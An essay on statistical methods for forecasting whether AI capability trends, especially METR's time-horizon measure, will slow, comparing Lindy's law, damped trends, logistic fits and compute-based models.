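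Progress in speech recognition stalled for years before researchers had good evidence of the cause. Error rates on recorded telephone conversations fell during the 1990s and then hardly moved for much of the 2000s, and researchers could not tell whether the problem was the data, the method or the task. Around 2011, deep neural networks cut the error rate by about a third, which suggested that the older statistical method had been the main obstacle. Neural networks were decades old by then, but few people had expected them to end the stall.

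Trend lines can also bend upward. AI Impacts (2019) found that land speed records went from rising 1.8 mph a year to rising 164 mph a year at about the time of the first jet-propelled vehicles.

Cases like these show that trends sometimes bend, but not how often, because people remember the trends that bent dramatically and forget the ones that carried on. They also show that a bend can be hard to foresee. The clock-speed engineers understood the cause and still misjudged the date, while the speech researchers had not agreed on a cause. A forecaster therefore needs to allow for a slowdown that nobody can yet explain.

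### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

Alexander proposes a default for trends whose causes are a mystery: they last about as long again as they have lasted already. This is Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians used to talk about one another's careers. For a trend that has lasted t years,

P(ends within x years) = x/(t + x)

Alexander writes that most people date the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. On that basis, it has a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of ending within seven.

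Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how the rule can follow from ignorance. Suppose a trend is equally likely to end in any year, at some rate k that nobody knows. Its chance of lasting t years is e^(−kt). If every rate between zero and a maximum K is equally plausible, averaging over them gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

For large t, this is close to 1/(Kt). The chance that a trend of age t lasts another x years is S(t + x)/S(t), which comes to t/(t + x), and the chance that it ends sooner is x/(t + x). Each year that the trend continues is evidence against the higher values of k, so its chance of lasting another x years rises with age, even though nothing about the trend itself has to grow stronger.

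The slogan is less precise than the formula. The remaining life in this calculation has a median equal to the trend's age, but its mean is infinite, because a few trends would last enormously long. Ord points out that a distribution whose mean remaining life equals its age is a different one. In general,

P(ends within x years) = 1 − (t/(t + x))^α

where α depends on how trends end:

| Assumption | α | Chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years |
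|---|---|---|
| The trend's health wanders at random, and it ends when this falls too low | 1/2 | 12% |
| The yearly risk is constant but unknown | 1 | 22% |
| The yearly risk grows in proportion to age, at an unknown rate | 2 | 40% |

With α = 2, the mean remaining life equals the trend's age, so taking "on average, it lasts as long again" literally gives 40% instead of 22%. It is also reasonable to assume that a trend's risk of ending rises over time if the trend is using up something limited. If that risk grows exponentially, as the risk of death does for people in old age, the rule fails and an older trend has less time left on average.

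### When did the trend begin?

Alexander admits that 2019 is an arbitrary date and says AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017. Starting in 2017 would make the trend nine years old and lower the two-year risk only slightly, to 18%. A later start would change the risk much more. Alexander writes that the time until a trend next changes shape should be about as long as the time since it last did. The last general change came with reasoning models in 2024, so the trend is about two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within two more.

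Part of this disagreement comes from counting different events. The change in 2024 was an acceleration. A forecaster estimating the chance of any change in slope should count from 2024, and the resulting 50% covers speed-ups as well as slowdowns. A forecaster estimating the chance of a first slowdown can keep the earlier start date, which leaves the estimate near 22%. It is a mistake to count from 2024 and treat the whole 50% as the risk of a slowdown.

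Even with the event settled, the rule is sensitive to its start date because age is its only evidence. One remedy is to add evidence from similar trends. Dorsch (2026), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes a standard way to do this, in which the unknown yearly risk has a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Roughly speaking, a is the number of similar trends that the forecaster has seen end, and b is the total number of years they lasted. Observing the present trend for t years adds t to b, which leads to

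P(ends within x years) = 1 − ((b + t)/(b + t + x))^a

With a = 1 and b = 0, this is Lindy's law again. Now suppose the forecaster has found five similar trends that ended (the lifetimes are invented):

| Evidence | Trend dated from 2019 | Trend dated from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | 22% | 50% |
| Five similar trends that lasted 8 years on average | 19% | 21% |
| Five similar trends that lasted 3 years on average | 35% | 43% |

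The percentages are again the chance of an end within two years. With five long-lived trends for comparison, the start date makes almost no difference. The choice of trends matters instead, and it is just as open to argument. Airspeed records, chip speeds and earlier AI benchmarks are all arguably similar. A list of only trends that have ended would also exaggerate the risk, so the forecaster should add to b the years of similar trends that are still going, and leave a unchanged.

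### What age can and can't tell a forecaster

The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 by a different argument. Someone who encounters something at a random moment has a 50% chance of being in the first half of its life, and a 95% chance of being in the middle 95%. Its remaining life should therefore be between 1/39 and 39 times its present age, with 95% confidence. Ord reports that Gott tested this on the 44 plays that were running in New York when his article appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted range.

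That record is impressive, but the range is almost too wide to use. For a seven-year-old trend, it runs from about two months to 273 years. Ord also explains that an estimate can be right on average without being accurate. If someone guessed every year that each person would live for as many more years as they had already lived, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, but the guesses would be far too low for babies and far too high for the elderly.

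Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, goes further, arguing that Gott's reasoning doesn't support predictions about a particular thing whose age is known. A 12-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching 24 just because half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives. In 1999, Caves found six dogs over the age of ten and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

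Caves accepts the formula when nothing is known about how long such things usually last. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend it on similar terms. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two erupting, one for the past few minutes and the other for years. The visitor would be much more surprised to see the second one stop. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that someone without data should go and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that data can be hard to get, and a forecaster may need an estimate in the meantime.

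AI progress lies somewhere between the dogs and the geysers. Nobody knows how many useful research ideas remain, but a forecaster can study the time scales of other parts of the process, using how long a data center takes to build and how much investors can spend. The rule is most useful for the remaining causes of a slowdown, after the forecaster has accounted for these. It gives little reason for great confidence in either direction, since reasonable versions of it put the two-year risk anywhere from 12% to 50%.

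### Damped trends

A forecaster can also let the slope fade gradually. In a damped trend, each further step is smaller than the one before by a factor φ, which lies between 0 and 1. If the present slope is b per step, the forecast h steps ahead is

present level + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Suppose a time horizon is doubling 1.7 times a year, and φ is 0.9. The forecast then has it doubling 1.53 times in the first year, 1.38 times in the second and 1.00 times in the fifth. After five years the total is 6.3 doublings, compared with 8.5 on the straight line, so the forecast horizon is slightly more than a fifth as long. The forecast eventually levels off, because its total growth can never exceed φ/(1 − φ) years of progress at the present rate. Here that limit is nine years of progress, or 15.3 doublings.

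A value of φ can be interpreted only if the length of a step is known. With monthly steps, a φ of 0.9 would allow only nine more months' worth of progress in total. A yearly φ of 0.9 is equivalent to a monthly φ of about 0.991.

Damping has a strong record in the M competitions, forecasting contests organized by the researcher Spyros Makridakis. Entrants forecast many real data series whose latest values the organizers have held back. Gardner and McKenzie, in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985), tested damping on the 1,001 series of the first competition and found it more accurate than methods that extend a straight line, particularly for forecasts far ahead. Two decades later, Gardner concluded in *Exponential smoothing* that a damped trend applied to every series was still difficult to beat.

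Gardner and McKenzie, in *Why the damped trend works* (2009), found the φ that best fitted each of the 3,003 series in the third competition. The best fit included some damping in 84% of the series, or in 70% when they set the starting values another way.

This is good evidence that forecasters in general extend trends too far, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because most of the series came from business and economics, where a rise in sales often fades within a few years. In Farmer and Lafond's data on technology, progress up to 11 years ahead was not significantly slower than a straight line on a logarithmic axis predicted. With φ = 0.9, progress over 11 years would be 44% less than the straight line predicts, and a general shortfall of that size would probably have shown up in the data. So for a technology, the evidence favors a yearly φ closer to 1 than to 0.9, unless the forecaster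 has a specific reason to expect a slowdown. A back-test on the measure itself can help the forecaster choose φ, but a record without any slowdowns will always favor 1.

### A gradual fade or a sudden stop

Gardner and McKenzie also show that φ can be read as a probability. In one of their models, a trend keeps its full slope b from one step to the next with probability φ, and otherwise stops for good. The chance that it is still going after i steps is φ^i, so the average progress over h steps is b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h), which equals the damped forecast. This version of the damped trend was the best fit for about a quarter of the series in the third competition.

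Read this way, φ = 0.9 means that progress has a 10% chance of stopping each year. The chance that it stops is 19% within two years and 41% within five. For a seven-year-old trend, Lindy's law gives 22% and 42%. The two approaches make almost the same allowance for a slowdown over the next five years, although they look quite different on a graph.

The damped curve on the graph can also mislead. It reaches 6.3 doublings after five years because it averages over many possible stopping dates. With φ = 0.9 and no noise, there is a 59% chance that the trend never stops during those five years and reaches the full 8.5, so the median forecast is 8.5 even though the average is 6.3. Labeling the damped curve the most likely outcome would be wrong if slowdowns are sudden, because progress would hardly ever follow that path.

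### Putting noise and breaks into one forecast

A single distribution can cover both noise and breaks. The easiest way to build one is to have a computer simulate the future several thousand times:

1. Draw a slope at random, allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate.
2. Draw the year in which the trend breaks, if it does, from Lindy's law or another rule.
3. Reduce the slope from that year on.
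4. Add a random shock for every year.
5. Record the level at the target date.

The share of simulations that reach a target is the forecast probability of reaching it. The forecaster has to decide how large the break is, because Lindy's law doesn't specify its size. A trend can "end" by stopping altogether or by continuing at half its former pace, and these produce very different forecasts.

Take the same illustration as before, with a slope of 1.7 doublings a year estimated from six yearly changes, a σ of 0.5 and a trend that is seven years old. The results after five years, in doublings, are:

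| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of at least 6 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 6.6 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 95% |
| Noise, and a break that halves the slope | 4.3 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 72% |
| Noise, and a break that stops progress | 0.5 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 61% |

The possibility of a break lowers the bottom of the range far more than the middle or the top. Allowing for a complete stop lowers the median by less than a year's progress, but the 10th percentile by more than three years' progress. Two forecasters could therefore nearly agree on the most likely date for some level of ability and still disagree about how much to prepare for a much later date.

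The chance of reaching a modest target also changes a great deal. A forecaster who allows only for noise is 95% confident of six doublings in five years, mostly because they assume progress won't slow down. But even with a 42% chance that progress stops completely within the five years, six doublings are still more likely than not.

These rows leave out speed-ups. The forecaster can include them by giving some of the simulated breaks a steeper slope, which mainly raises the top of the range. After the accelerations of 2024 and 2025, there is no obvious reason to exclude speed-ups. If breaks in both directions are about equally likely, a forecast that allows only for slowdowns will be too low on average.

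A forecaster can also count the same risk twice. Farmer and Lafond's errors already include the breaks in their 53 technologies, so someone who uses their wider range and then adds Lindy's law has counted some breaks twice. Lindy's law does need to be added when σ is estimated from a few years without a break. If the forecaster later adds a specific cause of slowdown, such as a limit on spending, the allowance for unexplained slowdowns should shrink, because the forecast now accounts for that cause separately.

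## Proposing a different curve

An allowance for unexplained slowdowns spreads the risk over every future date. A doubter who expects progress to slow at a particular time, or for a particular reason, can offer a competing model instead. This takes more than drawing a curve that flattens. The doubter has to state:

1. the quantity, which must be the one in the no-slowdown forecast, measured on the same version of the same test
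2. the curve, and preferably the mechanism behind it
3. the curve's parameters, with the data or argument they come from
4. the date by which the curve will have left the straight line by more than the measurement error
5. a probability
6. a result that would make the doubter give the model up

Both sides have to wait until the departure date before judging which curve fits better. The invented doubter from earlier starts at 16 hours and expects each doubling to take 1.3 times as long as the last. After six months, this curve is only about 10% below the straight line. METR (2026) describes the uncertainty in a single AI model's time horizon as often a factor of 2 in both directions, so an apparent winner at six months would mostly reflect noise. The curves don't differ by a factor of 2 until month 14, when the line gives about 254 hours and the doubter's curve 128.

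### Two curves from the University of Pennsylvania

The best-known competing model for METR's trend came out in February 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and fitted a logistic curve to them:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

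That is a strong claim. On a logistic curve with ceiling L and initial growth rate k,

growth rate = k(1 − h/L)

At the inflection point, h is half of L, so the growth rate is half its starting value. In a rough reconstruction, a logistic curve that has this inflection date and passes through METR's figures for o1 (39 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes) has a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

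The second curve has a mechanism. Ge and colleagues treat a model's ability as the product of base ability, which comes mainly from more data and larger models, and the gains from reasoning training:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Base ability (b) and reasoning (r) both follow logistic curves, and r counts only for models with reasoning switched on. The inflection point is 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. On this account, scaling up drove the early growth until it became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total rising. The total levels off unless there is another breakthrough of the same size.

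Ge and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a simpler case, the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially while all the curves are far below their ceilings. Its growth rate drops each time a curve levels off, and the product itself levels off after the last inflection point.

The theorem doesn't explain why METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024. In the simple case, growth can only slow down, because the logarithm of a logistic curve bends downward everywhere and so does the logarithm of a product of such curves. The fitted version can speed up, because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and a great deal later, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

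### Why the fit errors don't settle it

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. The last column is its square root, which gives a typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, spline parts | 512 | 23 minutes |
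| Two-part model, exponential parts | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic has by far the lowest error in the table, but every error is measured on the same 15 models used to fit the curves, which favors curves with more adjustable numbers. METR's line has two and the two-part model has six. With 15 data points, the BIC penalty described earlier requires a curve with four extra numbers to cut the squared error by at least 51%, and the two-part model cuts it by 40%. The single logistic has only one more number than METR's line and cuts the error by 92%, which is enough to outweigh the penalty.

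The two-part model with exponential parts, in the bottom row, becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it ought to be able to fit at least as well. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks, then scored them on a different measure. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Only the single logistic was fitted to minimize the error that the table reports. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

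Measuring errors in raw minutes also means that the newest models determine the fit. A curve that gives GPT-2 a time horizon of 2 minutes instead of 2 seconds is wrong by a factor of 60, but this adds only about 0.3 to the mean squared error. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 12.5. The reconstructed logistic curve misses older models by large factors with little effect on its error. It gives GPT-4 less than 20 seconds, when METR measured about 4 minutes, and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second.

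Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. An error of 30 minutes is very large for GPT-4 but small for a model with a horizon of 5 hours, so a fit that minimizes squared errors in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain measurements.

The result may depend entirely on the choice of scale. On a logarithmic axis, METR's points bend upward after 2024, and a logistic curve can only bend downward. The best logistic fit on that axis would probably have a ceiling so high that the curve would be indistinguishable from a straight line. Logistic curves fitted to the same 15 models could then put the inflection point either in June 2025 or too far away to estimate.

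### What the authors claimed, and the next results

In the abstract, Ge and colleagues write that the data do not support exponential growth, even over short periods, and that their goal is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. Later in the paper, they call continued exponential growth plausible and describe their model as an alternative to METR's, not a definitive rebuttal. *Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, kept the disclaimer but replaced the question in the title with a flat statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

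The narrower claim, that fifteen data points don't rule out a slowdown, is easier to defend. A good exponential fit had persuaded many people that the data did rule one out. The new title's claim would require evidence that growth had slowed, and that evidence depends on measuring errors in minutes.

METR had already published a result that seemed to count against the single logistic. According to METR (2026), the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite of tasks. METR's list of updates dates this result to 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper, but Ge and colleagues' data end before it. The estimate is well above a ceiling of three and a half hours, but the ceiling still falls within its wide confidence interval (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes).

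The result for Claude Opus 4.6 came out eleven days after the paper, and METR later corrected the estimated time horizon to about 12 hours. METR had changed its task suite before this result, and METR (2026) attributes the resulting shifts in time horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with the change. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.4 hours, less than half the new estimate. Only the most pessimistic reanalysis of Claude Opus 4.6, at 5.3 hours, falls below that ceiling, and it would fit the curve only if nearly all the growth the curve allows had already happened. This is strong evidence against the single logistic.

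Claude Opus 4.6's result hardly counts against the two-part model, which stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026. Extending the original seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives about 4 hours for February 2026 on the old suite, or 6.5 on the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 was well above both forecasts, so any evidence its result provides against the two-part model is also evidence against a seven-month doubling time. The 109-day doubling time that METR had found for models since 2024 comes much closer, giving about 11 hours.

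A real test of the two-part model needed results from after July 2026, but METR's original plot ended before then. Its last point, according to Fithian and Nguyen, is Claude Mythos in May. A rougher test is still possible because the model's equation limits how high the horizon can go. In the model, reasoning is at half its final level in June 2026 and base ability is already past half of its own, so the final horizon must be less than four times the June horizon. METR's seven-month trend gives a June horizon of about 6 hours, so the ceiling is below roughly 25 hours on the old suite, or 38 on the January 2026 one.

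By November, leading AI models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week. That is slightly above the highest ceiling the two-part model allows, and under that model AI should still have been well below the ceiling at that point. METR had changed its tasks again, and finishing some week-long tasks isn't the same as having a measured 50% horizon of a week. Even so, the second version now looks wrong too, though the case against it is weaker than the case against the first.

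| Requirement | Single logistic | Two-part model |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantity | METR's 50% time horizon | The same |
| Curve or mechanism | Curve only | Base ability multiplied by reasoning |
| Parameters | Fitted, three | Fitted, six |
| Departure from the straight line | Already under way | After about 3 July 2026 |
| Probability | None | None |
| Result that would refute it | Not stated, but a horizon far above the ceiling would | Not stated, and a new breakthrough would excuse a miss |

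The exception for breakthroughs is reasonable, but AI companies report advances so often that a defender could probably find one in 2026 to explain almost any result. Ge and colleagues say the whole forecast depends on how likely another breakthrough is, but they leave that judgment to others. A doubter who wanted to use the model could define a breakthrough in advance and state the probability of one within two years.

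### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

A logistic curve that is still far below its ceiling is almost exactly an exponential. Compared with the exponential it started out as, it falls short by

shortfall = h/L

so a curve at a twentieth of its ceiling is only 5% too low. The table compares a ceiling 20 times today's level with one 1,000 times today's level, assuming that the underlying exponential doubles every 3.6 months:

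| Doublings from now | Months from now | Shortfall, ceiling 20 times today's level | Shortfall, ceiling 1,000 times today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 7 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 11 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 4.25 | 15 | 50% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 18 | 63% | 3.1% |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of 50, but the curves are now only 5% apart. The lower curve will fall to half the higher one only after 4.25 more doublings, when it reaches its inflection point. A gap of that size is about the measurement error for a single AI model. Several models together could reveal the bend sooner. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizon errors are highly correlated because all the models take the same tasks, so the slope is more certain than any one model's horizon.

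The slope doesn't help much either. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* argues that early data can reveal a ceiling only through a slight slowing of the exponential. If the horizon doubles twice, from an eightieth of its ceiling to a twentieth, the doubling time lengthens from 3.65 months to 3.79, or by about four days. By comparison, METR's change of tasks in January 2026 moved its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 by 20 days.

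Better measurements might not solve the problem. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write S-shaped growth in a general form:

dy/dt = k × H(y) × y

The damping function H starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve, H falls in a straight line from the beginning, so perfect early data would reveal the ceiling. But real damping may not work this way. If H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half its ceiling, growth is exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period would contain no information about the ceiling.

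Sandberg and colleagues give a more realistic example with two simulated epidemics. A tenth of the population differs from the rest in its immunity, and in one epidemic the rest also take longer to become infectious. The case counts are the same for 18 days and then diverge sharply. A forecaster on day 18 could not tell which epidemic it was. Early AI progress could be similar if easy and hard tasks respond to different methods.

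Software will still return a ceiling and an inflection point, but the errors tend to follow a pattern. Sandberg and colleagues report that the fitted inflection point tends to be close to the date of the forecast, and the fitted ceiling about twice the current level. An inflection point in the distant future has almost no effect on the data so far, so a small dip in the last few points is enough to move the fitted one toward the present. Ge and colleagues' first curve fits the pattern, with an inflection point less than six months before their last data point and a ceiling below twice the latest horizon.

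One of Sandberg and colleagues' simulations makes estimating a curve's ceiling from early data look easier than it is. They drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But before seeing any data, they had assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so their average estimate would have been 1 even without data. That assumption may have influenced the results as much as the five points did.

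METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve. It says it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and that small differences in data from the left side of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Kwa and colleagues add that with only 12 frontier models, extra parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast. They call it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". Ge and colleagues say that Kwa and colleagues reported a logistic fit with an inflection point far in the future, but Kwa and colleagues' discussion of alternative curves reports no such fit.

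METR gives a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the trend, but that reason is not evidence that the ceiling is high. METR's claim that the logistic curve is a poor fit is also too strong, because a logistic curve with a high ceiling fits as well as the exponential.

A doubter who wants to use a logistic curve therefore needs a ceiling from a source other than the trend. Some quantities have a known limit. An epidemic can't infect more than the whole population, and a benchmark score can't pass 100%, so a logistic curve is a natural choice for the score on a single benchmark. Time horizons have no such limit, and Kwa and colleagues note that a sufficiently general AI could have an infinite time horizon. If the doubter has only the trend, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping will set in quickly. They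 also mention the forecaster Theodore Modis's method of fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling.

### Who has to justify what

In the Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids, Alexander ranks Ge and colleagues' paper first in a mock hall of fame for premature predictions that a curve would flatten. He then challenges people who claim that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they claim to understand how AI progress works, he thinks they should produce their model, including the growth of data centers and the speed of algorithmic progress, and explain where existing models go wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, he says they should explain why they don't accept Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

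Critics of trend lines reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever extends the line, because someone who can't say what caused the past rise has no grounds for assuming that it will continue. For example, if a company's revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion, six more years at that pace would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 20 times what the world produces in a year. People would reject that forecast, however well the line fitted, because they know something about what limits a company's sales.

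The critics are right that a close fit doesn't explain anything and that known limits should override a trend. But "unsupported" is too strong for a forecast of a year or two. Farmer and Lafond tested trend lines on 53 technologies without a causal account of any of them, and the forecasts were still useful, with errors of a predictable size. Having a causal account also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Von Foerster and his co-authors had one for their population curve, as did Ge and colleagues for their two-part model.

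The critics' argument also applies to doubters. Someone who doesn't know why progress has been fast can't say when it will slow, so not knowing the causes justifies a wide range of dates for a slowdown, but not an early date. Alexander is right about this, and right that being sure AI will stay below some level is a strong claim that needs reasons.

His default is less neutral than it looks, however, because ignorance can be applied to different things. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows nothing about the ceiling might use a rule much like Lindy's law for the level instead of the age:

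P(ceiling is more than m times today's level) = 1/m

This rule gives an even chance that the ceiling is less than twice today's level. If today's time horizon is 16 hours, the rule gives at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 167 hours, a working month. A straight-line trend that doubles every 3.6 months would get there in about a year, and Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend an 88% chance of lasting another year. The two rules are both meant to work without assumptions, but one gives at most 10% and the other 88% for nearly the same event.

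The rule about levels would have given time horizons about one chance in 4,000 of doubling twelve times from GPT-2's level, which is roughly what they had done by the time of o3. This is strong evidence against using the rule for time horizons. It also shows that a default needs to be defended like any other assumption, and that appealing to ignorance isn't enough.

The burden of proof should depend on how confident a forecast is rather than which side it takes. A forecaster who gives a month-long horizon a 95% chance within a year has to explain why the causes of progress are so unlikely to weaken in that time, and a doubter who gives it 5% has to identify what will stop it and when. Someone who says 60% has less to explain, but should still be able to say which results would change the estimate. Ge and colleagues went further than most doubters by publishing a mechanism and dates, which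 allowed later results to count against them. Their weak point was the ceiling, which they took from the trend itself. A firmer ceiling would have to come from evidence about what drives progress, such as how long spending on compute can keep growing.

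## Deriving a slowdown from the causes of progress

Someone who doubts that a trend will continue can also forecast the causes of progress. AI companies need chips, electricity and money to keep adding compute, and a forecaster can study how long those will last without using benchmark results. If compute has driven progress and its growth will slow in 2028, progress should slow at about the same time, by an amount the forecaster can calculate. Ge and colleagues' curves did not include compute or any other cause of progress, so their dates came from the shape of the data alone.

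This approach replaces one uncertain forecast with two, because the forecaster has to know both how strongly the driver affects the measure and how the driver will change.

### How compute raises time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this method to METR's trend. They treat the 50% time horizon, Y, as depending on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

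Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency has the meaning given in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With better software, a company needs less compute to reach the same level of ability. If efficiency (A) doubles, a training run with the same compute achieves what used to take twice as much.

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use compute. Whitfill and colleagues call this E and borrow an equation from the economics of research:

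dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the point where the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the slope on a logarithmic axis. Algorithms therefore keep improving at the same pace only if experimental compute keeps growing at the same pace. If training and experimental compute both grow in step with a company's total research compute, the result is

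growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Compute thus raises the time horizon in two ways, through larger training runs and through more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95, which would mean that the two routes matter almost equally.

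The forecast doesn't need any of these values. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so the ratio between the two rates was also constant. If it stays constant,

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose compute growth halves, from fourfold a year to twofold. Horizon growth then halves too, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

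### The check on Llama and Qwen

The formula works only if γ stays the same as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the amount of compute differs. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

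On logarithmic axes, a single slope for both families and all the benchmarks explained 91% of the variation left after allowing each its own starting level. Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses compute inefficiently for a large model. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The data covered about four orders of magnitude of compute.

This is reasonable support for the first equation, but the horizons leveled off slightly at the top of the range. A curve that allows for this fits better (97%). Under that curve, a compute slowdown would delay a week-long horizon by seven years relative to the trend, compared with two years under constant γ. The test also doesn't cover the equation for algorithmic progress, which accounts for nearly half of compute's estimated effect.

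### Why later milestones slip further

To project compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported by The Information, and assumed that growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

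A month-long horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. The longer delay follows from simple arithmetic. If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate at date s, a milestone that the trend would have reached at a later date T slips by

delay = (T − s) × (1/f − 1)

Suppose growth falls to 30% of its old rate at the start of 2028. If the 50% horizon was due to reach a milestone 18 months after that, it would get there 3.5 years late. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so at the old rate of seven months per doubling, it would reach the same length 16 months after the 50% horizon. With the slowdown, it would get there 6.7 years late, because more of the growth it needs would happen after the slowdown begins.

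A slowdown doesn't delay a milestone that is due before it begins. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it goes from 16 hours to a month in about a year. Someone who extrapolates from the recent slope could therefore accept the whole argument about compute and still expect no delay to the one-month milestone.

### Who does the research

The biggest assumption is that compute is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress. The equation doesn't include researchers, whether human or AI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more compute.

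An appendix adds labor as a second input, which changes the result little. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put labor's weight in research at about two thirds and compute's at one third, and OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. With these numbers, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which lengthens a 7-month doubling time to about 13 months.

AI systems that do research could change the result much more. In the same equation, if compute has been growing 3.5-fold a year and its growth halves, effective research labor would have to grow about sixfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep time horizons growing as fast as before. Hiring can't achieve that, but AI systems that take over research work might, at least for a while.

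The answer is very sensitive to labor's weight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts that weight between 12% and 35%. At 25%, labor would have to grow almost 150-fold a year to make up for the same slowdown. Forecasters who agree about future compute can therefore make very different forecasts of progress if they weight labor differently.

### A boost from reinforcement learning that runs out

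A different argument for a slowdown became popular in early 2026, after METR's revision showed horizons doubling in well under seven months. Developers had recently begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, starting from a small share of their training compute. While the share was small, they could increase it much faster than their total compute:

growth of reinforcement learning compute = growth of total compute + growth of its share

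No share can exceed 100%, so the last term must eventually fall to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 40-fold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share is 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total, fourfold a year.

If the argument is right, time horizon growth will start to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 or during 2027. Progress made during the boost would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times as long as after two years of doubling every seven months.

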